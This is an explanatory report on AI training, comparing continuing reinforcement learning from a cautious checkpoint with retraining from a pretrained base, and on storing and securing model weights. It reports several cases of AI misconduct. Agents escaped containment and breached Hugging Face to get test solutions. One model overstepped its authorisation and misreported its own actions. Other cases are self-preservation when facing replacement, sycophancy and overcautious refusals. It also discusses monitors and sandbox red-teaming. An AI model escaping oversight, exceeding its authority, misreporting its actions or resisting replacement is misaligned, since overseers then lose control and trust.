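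Attempts to delete knowledge from a model give an idea of how much training it takes to do lasting damage. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods, which try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. On a 6-billion-parameter model, the harshest method lowered accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to as low as 58.2%. With several of the methods, one round of training on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. This could partly be new learning, because the model was trained on the deleted material again, but training on unrelated text also restored performance, though more slowly.

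When Xu and colleagues made a series of deletions, up to 100 in one model, performance in some runs collapsed on both the material they targeted and the material they were trying to keep, and retraining did not restore it. Other runs collapsed just as visibly but recovered fully. Low scores alone therefore could not distinguish a damaged model from one whose knowledge was hidden. Prompting could not either, because even five worked examples in the prompt failed to restore a collapsed model that later recovered through fine-tuning.

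### Knowledge the base never had

Going back to the pretrained base helps only if the base has the missing capability. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models that lacked certain knowledge from the start. They removed documents related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general tests but did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one version of the test.

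Unlike a password-locked model, a filtered model does not recover after a few examples. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the models still failed to learn much of it. In earlier work, several hundred steps of training had consistently been enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining. Training on unrelated text did not improve the filtered models' performance on the missing subject, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

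Suppose the coding agent's developer had removed all material on parallel algorithms from the pretraining data. The base would know as little about the compact routine as the conservative checkpoint, and the developer would have to teach the routine to whichever model it started from. Supplying the information in the prompt might be easier. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The researchers suggest that a provider could let trusted users' models consult a database of withheld material, which would make the knowledge available without changing the weights.

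Filtering appears to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments where removing toxic text from pretraining data did not reliably make models safer, and suggest that filtering works when the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. Avoiding code that reviewers cannot check is a tendency, so the agent's caution probably comes from fine-tuning, even if its developer also filtered the pretraining data. The biology results come from multiple-choice tests on models of a single size without instruction tuning, so it is unclear how far they apply to a coding agent.

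### Strategies that training never discovered

In the password experiments, the researchers knew the hidden skill existed because they had trained the model to use it. Half of the locking process trained the model on good answers to prompts with the password, so it kept practising the skill while learning to hide it. The coding agent had no such practice with the compact routine. The story-writing models had no such practice with twists either but still regained them quickly, so practice may not be essential, at least for simple skills in small models.

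Greenblatt and colleagues tried to make their test more realistic by training small models, with 18 million parameters, that were locked from the start rather than by later fine-tuning. These models needed two to four times as many examples to recover the capability, but still only a small number. Among the models locked by fine-tuning, those with more locking data were harder to unlock. The researchers also warn that a natural hidden capability may be less prominent than one they deliberately strengthened, and that a real model may never use it during reinforcement learning.

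The compact routine is a fairly favourable case, because the base already writes it occasionally and the developer knows what to look for. Cautious training may also have kept the agent from strategies it would have discovered only through long, unrestricted reinforcement learning, perhaps the programming equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. Such a strategy was never a finished skill in the conservative checkpoint or the base, so neither a few examples nor a restart can recover it. Examples were the most reliable remedy in these experiments, but nobody has examples of a strategy that hasn't been discovered.

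The starting points could still differ in how easily agents trained from them discover new strategies. The conservative checkpoint is better at programming, so it may be able to carry out a difficult idea that the base would get wrong. But if fine-tuning has left it with low entropy, it may try fewer ideas. To measure the difference, researchers could train two agents from the same base, one without restrictions and one under cautious rewards, and identify strategies that only the unrestricted agent learned. They could then continue training the cautious agent and train a new agent from the base, using the same new reward for both and no examples from the unrestricted agent. They would record how much training each needed to find those strategies.

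## What AI developers have done

AI companies often have to decide which checkpoint to train next, though seldom because an earlier model was too cautious. Some have published their choice, and a few have explained it. None of them compared continuing from a conservative checkpoint with retraining from the pretrained base under otherwise equal conditions, so their accounts are more useful for learning what is practical at full scale and what developers worry about than for judging which route works better.

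### Anthropic's weekly retraining

Wolf and colleagues cite Anthropic's early work as an example of starting every round of RLHF from the same checkpoint. In Anthropic's own paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues confirm that they "retrain a new model per iteration" instead of training one model repeatedly. All their RLHF models started from a context-distilled model, which behaved without any prompt much like a plain language model prompted with conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This starting point came before any reinforcement learning but was not the pretrained base.

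The team pooled the crowdworkers' comparisons from every round. They updated the models about once a week for roughly five weeks, mostly using models with 52 billion parameters. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had. Frequent restarts were evidently affordable for a large model in 2022, when developers spent far less on reinforcement learning than they do now.

Bai and colleagues do not say why they restarted, but they mention that RLHF tends to lower a policy's entropy, which would make the next set of comparisons less varied. To counter this, they collected comparisons from several policies from different rounds and points in training. Restarting would have helped too, because entropy lost in one round would not carry over to the next through the weights. The KL penalty can't have done much to limit the loss of entropy, because its coefficient was 0.001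 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so it usually lowered a policy's reward by less than 0.1.

The team also ran a controlled experiment that varied the data but not the starting point. They trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the start of the project and another on a mixture of the same size, a third of which came from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Newer comparisons can therefore improve a policy that starts from an early checkpoint, but nobody tested the same comparisons on a policy that had already been through RLHF.

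An earlier episode in the project is closer to the coding agent's situation. Many of the policies had become overcautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected comparisons on harmful requests. Crowdworkers had been asked to choose the more harmful of two answers, so the models learned what to avoid but had few examples of a thoughtful reply to learn from, and a bare refusal was enough to earn a high score.

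The team partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Every RLHF model began from the context-distilled checkpoint, so the less cautious policies did not start from the weights of the overcautious ones. Some later answers were still slightly overcautious, probably because the comparisons that had caused the problem were still in the training data. The coding agent's developer would run the same risk by reusing the old reviewers' scores.

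Other researchers describe a similar cycle in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), for agents that built towers of objects on request. They collected 55,000 episodes with an agent that had learned by imitation, fitted a reward model to human feedback, and used it to train an agent with reinforcement learning. They then updated the reward model with further data and trained a new agent against it. They call this a proof of concept, and it covered only two rounds of a single task.

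### Returning to the base with a newer model's answers

A developer can go back to old weights and still benefit from what a newer model has learned. In expert iteration, the latest model writes many answers, and the developer trains on the ones that pass some check. This training can start from an older checkpoint, because the selected answers reflect what the newer model learned.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) taught a 6-billion-parameter model to reason step by step by fine-tuning it on solutions it had written that reached the correct answer. The latest model wrote each new batch of solutions, but the researchers started every round of fine-tuning from the original pretrained weights to avoid overfitting.

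In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) also retrained the base model in each round, and briefly compared this with continuing from the previous round's model. Retraining gave similar results on the tasks used for training and better results on other tasks, which is some evidence that restarting limits unwanted changes to the rest of a model's behaviour. However, neither team changed its test of a correct answer between rounds, so neither had to undo anything that an earlier round had taught on purpose.

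The Chinese company DeepSeek used a similar approach for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which it released in January 2025. The training had four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the pretrained base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand worked solutions.
2. They trained the result with reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks with checkable answers.
3. They sampled answers from this intermediate model and kept about 600,000 good ones on reasoning tasks. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.
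4. They ran a final round of reinforcement learning on a wider range of tasks.

The final model started from the base but learned much of its reasoning from an intermediate model's answers. This shows that a developer can keep the skills from a long reinforcement learning run while discarding the weights. It does not show that the restart was necessary, because DeepSeek did not publish a version that continued from the intermediate model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the company extended the method to several domains, using a separate specialist model to generate the training data for each.

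For the coding agent, this method has the same drawback as using the conservative checkpoint as a teacher, because the checkpoint's answers would almost never contain the compact routine.

A step from *STaR* might help. When the model failed a problem, Zelikman and colleagues showed it the correct answer, asked for a solution that led there, and trained on that solution as if the model had written it without help. The coding agent's developer could similarly ask the conservative checkpoint for a compact parallel routine, verify it with the new review tools, and leave the request out of the training example. This would work only if the agent could still write the routine when asked.

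### Building one stage of reinforcement learning on another

Many developers continue from the latest weights when a new stage of training adds a skill. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes how an NVIDIA team trained models of up to 14 billion parameters in stages, first with RLHF and then on instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering. Each stage started from the previous stage's final weights.

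The team trained in separate stages for mostly practical reasons. Answers in different domains vary greatly in length and in how long they take to check, so training on all the domains together slows the run and makes it hard to choose good settings. With separate stages, the team could choose settings for each domain.

They found that later stages rarely lowered scores in domains the models had already trained on, and sometimes raised them. Starting with RLHF also improved the models' reasoning. Earlier reinforcement learning therefore does not always make a model harder to train, even after several changes of reward.

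These stages taught different skills, though, and none penalised something that a later stage would reward. The same is true of the NVIDIA team's eight consecutive runs in *Scaling Up RL* and of the three-week extension to the Olmo 3 run. In all three projects, the developers continued from a model whose behaviour they still wanted. None of these reports describes a case like the coding agent's, where the developer wants to keep most of what the agent has learned but reverse one part of it.

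### Runs that OpenAI paused in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In response, OpenAI paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each type of work separately before letting that work resume, and said the process greatly disrupted and delayed its research.

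OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the larger runs were for future versions of its Astra model, and that the company held them until it had set higher safety and security standards for their training environment. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

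OpenAI has not said publicly whether that run resumed from saved weights. It wrote that it had "restarted" a "previously paused" run, which suggests that training had begun and then resumed where it stopped. But it had earlier described the runs on hold as "planned", so the run may have made little or no progress before the pause. The episode therefore can't count as an example of either continuing or starting over.

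A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, fixed the weaknesses they found and tightened its network restrictions. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date. Neither report mentions which weights OpenAI resumed from.

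After an incident like this, it could matter which weights a developer continues training from. If training had rewarded an answer that a model obtained through a loophole, any checkpoint saved afterwards might be more likely to look for loopholes, and closing that one would not change that. The developer might go back to a checkpoint from before the first rewarded breach, if it had saved one and could tell when the breaches began. OpenAI has not said whether its training rewarded the behaviour.

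Most of the changes during the two pauses concerned containment and monitoring, not the reward. OpenAI does credit Astra's better behaviour partly to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning". In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also credits changes to pretraining and does not say how much each change contributed. A developer who wanted similar pretraining changes could not get them by continuing from a conservative checkpoint or retraining from the existing base, and would have to train a new base or pretrain the old one further.

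### Models that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI also restored the previous version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after updating it. Users had found that the new version flattered them and endorsed doubtful ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that, together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

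This rollback changed which model people used but did not determine where the next round of training would start. It does show why keeping a working checkpoint is useful, since OpenAI could restore the old behaviour much faster than it could have trained a replacement. The withdrawn version was overoptimised, not conservative, so returning to the older model removed an unwanted behaviour but did not recover any suppressed strategy.

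OpenAI shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September 2026, before its planned October release. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond what it was authorised to do without checking with the user, and in some tests it misreported its own actions.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI is investigating what caused the cancelled model's problems and hopes to build future GPT-6 models from the same base. If "base" has its usual meaning of the pretrained model, OpenAI would keep the pretraining and repeat at least some of the fine-tuning. This would be the most prominent recent example of a developer choosing to restart, but OpenAI has not published a training plan.

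GPT-6.1 Astra was too bold, which is the opposite of the coding agent's problem. Reinforcement learning can penalise overstepping directly if the model oversteps often enough. A model that oversteps in 5% of attempts, for example, has a 96% chance of doing so at least once in 64 attempts. Continuing training should therefore be easier from a bold checkpoint than from a conservative one, which rarely produces the behaviour that training needs to reward.

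A developer has a different reason to restart if the model misreports its work. Penalising the false reports that overseers catch could teach the model to avoid detection, as could rewards based on a monitor. Restarting from weights saved before the model began misreporting avoids training a model that already misleads its overseers. This reason would not apply to a conservative checkpoint that reports its work honestly.

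Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "model laziness". If OpenAI restarted from the pretrained base, it would have to train the model again for any of these improvements that came from fine-tuning. The improvements may also be hard to separate from the fault, because a model that persists when a task gets difficult has more chances to overstep. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off, and that the aim was a model that respects its limits but keeps working on hard tasks.

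### Research on choosing and keeping checkpoints

Companies rarely publish their rules for choosing a starting checkpoint, but a growing research literature covers the subject. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 301 studies on running reinforcement learning for language models. It does not include a poll of developers, so it shows what researchers have tested and recommended, which may differ from what the largest companies do.

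Several of those studies examine how to choose a checkpoint for reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues found that a high score after SFT does not reliably predict a high one after reinforcement learning. The model's loss on unseen examples and its pass@k at large k were better predictors. Aphale and Liu linked poor results to overtrained checkpoints that gave less varied answers, and proposed measuring entropy before reinforcement learning starts. This agrees with the experiment in which 32 epochs of SFT produced a better checkpoint but a worse final model.

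Zhang and colleagues also conclude that developers should choose the starting model together with the tasks and the source of feedback. On this view, a developer whose oversight improves should reconsider the starting model, even if the old one suited the old reward. But the studies mostly compare models and checkpoints that have not yet been through reinforcement learning, so they offer little guidance on a checkpoint already trained this way on a different reward.

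The available software makes it easier to continue a training run than to decide whether to continue it. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks for training language models with reinforcement learning. Thirteen can recover an interrupted run, and five have some mechanism for accepting or rejecting a new version of a model, but none has a mechanism for assessing the starting model. Developers can load any compatible checkpoint, but they have to choose one themselves.

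To resume a run exactly after a failure in the part of the system that updates the model, the developer needs the saved training state and a record of which data the run has already used, not just the weights. One system in the survey, WeChat-YATT, saves both so that a run can continue on a different number of GPUs. The coding agent's developer has less use for an exact copy of the old training state, because the reward is about to change and the optimiser's old statistics may not suit the new one.

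Rules for keeping checkpoints can also limit a developer's later options. One proposed system, which its designers tested in simulation, stops training after several consecutive declines in evaluation scores, keeps the best checkpoint, and frees the hardware. Such a rule protects against keeping a worse model just because it is newer. But if the evaluation reflects the old reviewers' preferences, the "best" checkpoint may have almost stopped writing the compact routine, and an earlier one that still writes it in 1% of attempts would score lower.

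Average scores can hide this kind of loss. Harmon and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, separately count the questions a model got right before training but wrong afterwards and those it got right only afterwards. A developer could count lost and gained strategies the same way at each saved checkpoint, and use the counts to help decide which checkpoints to keep. Zhang and colleagues recommend that version histories link each change to the evidence for it and to the effects that later versions inherit. With such a record, the coding agent's developer could find the last checkpoint saved before the old reviewers' scores began to suppress the compact routine, if it still exists.

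## The costs and risks of keeping unrestricted weights

A developer can retrain from the pretrained base only if it has kept those weights. If the coding agent's developer deleted the base after releasing the cautious agent, it would have to continue from that agent or pay for pretraining again. Keeping the base takes little disk space, but the developer has to guard the weights for as long as they exist.

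### What a restart needs

The base model's weights are the hardest part to replace. To repeat the fine-tuning, the developer also needs the SFT examples, the prompts, the human comparisons, the reward models, the training environments and the code that connects them. The old reward model is worth keeping even though its scores are out of date, because the developer may want to subtract them from the new reward.

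Weights usually take 2 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes 2 terabytes (TB). To resume an interrupted run exactly, the developer also needs the optimiser's state. With Adam, this typically means a more precise copy of each weight and two running averages for it, at 4 bytes each. The total is then 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for the same model.

Large cloud providers charge very roughly $25 per terabyte per month for ordinary storage. At that price, storing the weights costs $600 a year and storing the full training state costs $4,200. A hundred checkpoints would cost $60,000 a year without the optimiser's state and $420,000 with it. A developer who plans to train under a new reward can usually do without the optimiser's state.

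The model's past answers are also cheap to store. At about 4 bytes per token, a hundred million answers of 10,000 tokens each take 4 TB. The developer may need to keep them for other reasons. In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for records of what its agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The new review tools could rescore old answers from the same records.

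Training environments are harder to keep working. Each depends on particular versions of other software, and an environment that was safe for an older model may not contain a newer one. OpenAI raised its security requirements for research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved and upgraded their environments. A developer who returns to a two-year-old base with two-year-old environments would probably need to do similar work. Continuing from the conservative checkpoint would require much of the same work if the new training reused those environments.

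### What a thief would gain

A pretrained base has not learned to refuse requests. Someone who steals one can put worked examples in the prompt, or briefly fine-tune the model on example answers, then ask for anything it can produce.

Most of a developer's other protections would not work if someone stole the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on risks of severe harm, describes three kinds of protection against malicious users. One is robustness, which includes training a model to refuse and removing dangerous knowledge from it. The others are monitoring how people use the model and limiting access to people the company trusts. The company applies these two on its own servers, so neither restrains someone running a stolen copy elsewhere.

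A conservative checkpoint keeps its refusals if it is stolen, but they give only partial protection, because a few hundred steps of further training can remove safeguards of this kind. The checkpoint may even be more useful to a thief than the pretrained base, because it already has the coding skills it gained from reinforcement learning. A thief with only the base would have to do that training, which for an agent like Cursor's Composer 1.5 could take more compute than pretraining did.

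The most valuable target would therefore be a fully trained model with few or no refusals. Developers deliberately make such models for capability tests. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version "that has a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. This version may not strictly be an unrestricted checkpoint, since it may have gone through the restricting training and then lost its effects, but it would be just as useful to a thief.

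The compact sorting routine is harmless, so a thief would gain little by recovering it. The danger in storing the coding agent's base is that it might help with other tasks without refusing, such as writing malicious software. How serious this is depends on what the base has learned, so filtering the pretraining data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would make both the stored base and the released agent less dangerous.

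### Attackers and security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, set out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) to give developers and policymakers a common vocabulary for this problem. Irregular's summary of the same name, from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack. RAND estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop:

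| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND advised developers to keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Both are easier for a stored base, which can stay encrypted and offline until the next restart, than for a model in service, which has to run on many machines at once. A developer could reasonably aim for a higher level of security for its archive than it achieves for its products.

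The risk of theft grows with time and with the number of copies. Suppose each location where the developer keeps the base has an independent 1% chance per year of a successful theft. With one location, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With five, it is about 39%. Real locations share passwords, administrators and software flaws, so their risks are not independent, and a single intruder might reach all of them. The developer also has to know where all its copies are to protect them.

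### Insiders and models with access

Insiders are a particular problem for an archive because someone has to be able to open it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements, lists encryption of unreleased weights, multi-party approval for access, detailed logs, screening of employees and contractors, and monitoring for unusual activity. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also cut back standing privileges after the July incident. These are access rights that employees or programs hold even when they aren't using them.

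In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published non-binding plans for similar controls, which its policy page still lists. Employees would have to give a reason and get a colleague's approval before receiving temporary access to weights, with as few permissions as possible. The company also planned to plant fake model weights to catch intruders. In May 2025, however, it narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard, a stricter set of protections for more capable models, so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Although Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, the 2025 change shows that a company can describe strong controls on employees without promising that they will stop a skilled one.

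The intruder could also be a model. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then gained higher privileges and moved between machines in the company's research environment. They later obtained test solutions from Hugging Face. The article does not mention any theft of weights, but an agent that can move through a research cluster might reach checkpoints stored there, including less restricted versions of itself. Storing the weights offline avoids this risk until the developer loads them.

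OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI tested its new system on a simulation of the July incident, an attack it already knew about, and found that the system could have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### Why unrestricted versions stay in use

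Inside a company, these models are rarely locked away. Safety work itself creates uses for them.

Capability testing needs model versions that rarely refuse, and security testing also needs capable models. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack the company's own sandboxes (the closed environments in which models run), subject to a safety analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from.

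Outside assessors may also use saved checkpoints. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that test or study AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's description of what assessors may use, which includes model checkpoints, source code and training data. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months. One claim it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's safeguards. Saved checkpoints make such a claim easier to test because assessors can see how a model's behaviour changed during training.

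Investigators need old checkpoints for similar reasons. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for researchers to find the causes of serious misbehaviour by removing parts of the training or resampling from the model. If a developer keeps only its latest weights, investigators can study the fault but may have to repeat the training to learn where it began.

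These uses are strong reasons to keep the weights, but each also puts a copy where more people and programs can reach it. A developer can limit this exposure by letting researchers send prompts to a model without being able to download it. That works for sampling and most tests, though studies that change the weights need more direct access. The developer can also delete low-refusal versions after each round of testing and rebuild them from a protected copy when needed.

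### What policies and laws cover

Company policies and laws differ on whether they apply to a model that is kept in storage or used only by employees. The table covers the two OpenAI documents, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), and state laws from California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act). Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

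| Policy or law | Weights in storage | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Unclear, since its Risk Reports cover "all our deployed models" | Covered if "deployed" includes deployment to employees |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Security controls from the High capability level; safeguards during development at Critical | Significant agents that substantially advance the frontier |
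| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | "Storage" is in the definition of risk, and security controls apply to unreleased weights | In some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight |
| EU code | Security duties last until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights | Less clear, because the AI Act applies to models on the EU market |
| SB 53 | "Storage" is in the definition of catastrophic risk, and large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights | Large developers must assess the risks and send summaries to the state |
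| RAISE Act | Probably similar to California | Probably similar to California |

The New York entries are tentative. Legislators revised the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but the act's exact scope will depend on how the state applies it.

These texts mostly require developers to protect stored weights, not to test them, and they tie testing to development, use or release. OpenAI's governance framework, for example, includes storage in its definition of risk, but its assessments apply to models deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. A developer could therefore keep an untested base for years without breaching its own policy, as long as it kept the weights secure. That is defensible while the base is only stored, since stored weights do nothing by themselves, but the developer may know little about the base's abilities when it decides how well to guard it.

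The EU code has the clearest rule on how long developers must protect weights. Its security commitments last until the weights are public or securely deleted. Models less capable than at least one model anyone can download are exempt. As open models improve, an old base will eventually become exempt, and by then a thief would have little reason to steal it.

Under California's definition, a conservative checkpoint could be a frontier model while its pretrained base is not. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the checkpoint's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ would make it a frontier model. On a plain reading, the base would fall below the threshold, even though it is the version without refusals. This difference will matter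 more if post-training keeps growing relative to pretraining.

OpenAI's own framework avoids this problem by basing its thresholds on capability instead of compute. Models with High capability need security controls during development, and models with Critical capability need further safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The framework does not mention stored bases, but it would be sensible to give the same protection to a base that could be turned back into Astra with some months of training. The rules may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

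### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers every model it uses significantly inside the company from then on. One reason was that some of its models had taken unsafe actions in tests when they faced replacement, and keeping their weights might lessen that tendency. Anthropic also said that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models may have interests that deserve some consideration.

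This promise covers finished models, which for the coding agent means the conservative checkpoint. It might not cover a pretrained base that employees never made significant use of, or most intermediate checkpoints. A developer who made the same promise and deleted everything else would have only the restricted agent and no earlier checkpoint to restart from.

The promise also makes protection a permanent expense, since a company that promises never to delete a model must keep guarding it. Anthropic's security policy has been less permanent, with eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy published between September 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic says that in the early versions it promised stricter safeguards, including protection against theft of weights, if a model passed certain capability levels. Keeping weights for the company's lifetime would be safer if the company also promised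 to protect them for that long.

### Who may approve a restart

None of these policies has a rule specifically for going back to an old base. The nearest is a proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable, like those engineers prepare in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that AI models are harder to analyse rigorously than the systems in those fields.

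In the intended process 卜 describes, someone outside the authoring team looks for holes in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent. The training team must respond to it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if a new problem undermines the case.

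The requirement applies to both starting and continuing a reinforcement learning run, so the coding agent's developer would need a safety case for either route. It would not need one to keep the base model or take it out of storage. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express notes, and a restart may begin with supervised fine-tuning. A developer using this process should therefore seek approval before loading the old weights. Otherwise, the team could have a working unrestricted model before anyone had reviewed the plan.

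Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decisions on deployment and risk. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but leadership can decide without it. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The newer vetoes let more people stop a run, but all of those people are senior managers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi argues that the board and members of the technical staff should also have a veto, so that the power is not limited to one level of management.

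Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was set up to hold the company to its public mission. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports, and it approves the reviewers. Such a review checks the company's account of its risks but is not a procedure for approving individual training runs.

For the coding agent, the team that wants a faster agent is poorly placed to judge whether the new review tools are good enough, because it benefits if they are approved. A sensible arrangement would have the people responsible for oversight certify the tools, after testing them on models trained to evade detection, and have someone else approve the release of the weights.

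### What the new model needs to pass

Results from the conservative checkpoint are weak evidence about a model retrained from the base, because the two share only their pretraining. The retrained model needs its own tests of capability, refusals and honesty. Refusals need particular attention because retraining from the base can lose wanted behaviour, as happened when Jin and colleagues skipped SFT.

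Continuing from the conservative checkpoint keeps more of the tested behaviour, but it can also make a developer complacent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework states that a model fine-tuned from one below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. If the cautious agent tested below High partly because its training had suppressed some strategies, that exception would apply, because further training under the new reward is meant to bring those strategies back. The framework also treats any single capability test as a lower bound, which is especially apt for a conservative checkpoint.

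European rules could require more paperwork on either route. Under its governance framework, OpenAI will update its safety report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if further post-training materially changes the model's capabilities and undermines the basis for accepting its risks. It will also consider an update every six months for its most capable models.

Testing costs do not necessarily favour either route. In the earlier example, continuing costs 8 units, restarting costs 20, and continuing first is cheaper if the chance of a stall, q, is below 0.6. Now add 5 units of safety testing for any model the developer intends to release. A stalled model never reaches that stage, so the expected cost of continuing first is

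8 + 5(1 − q) + q(20 + 5) = 13 + 20q

Restarting at once costs 25, and the threshold is still 0.6. If the restarted model needs twice as much testing because more of its behaviour is new, the comparison is between 13 + 25q and 30, and the threshold rises to 0.68.

Monitoring during training also barely changes the threshold for choosing between the two routes if both rely on the same kind of reinforcement learning, because it increases the compute for each by roughly the same proportion. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's system adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

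A restart also sends the model back to an early stage of OpenAI's process, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, which suits a base model that has not learned any rules about what it may access.

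### Keeping, sealing or deleting

A developer can keep every checkpoint, keep only the base under stronger protection, or delete all unrestricted versions.

Keeping every checkpoint gives the developer the most choice later. The best place to restart may be a checkpoint from just before the cautious rewards began to suppress the compact routine, rather than the base or the final agent. Nobody can identify that checkpoint in advance, because the developer doesn't yet know which strategies it will be able to approve with future tools. Investigators may need the same files. Storing a hundred checkpoints costs far less than repeating even a modest training run. But the developer then has to protect a hundred sets of weights, many of them for models that rarely refuse requests, and researchers will be tempted to use them because they are available.

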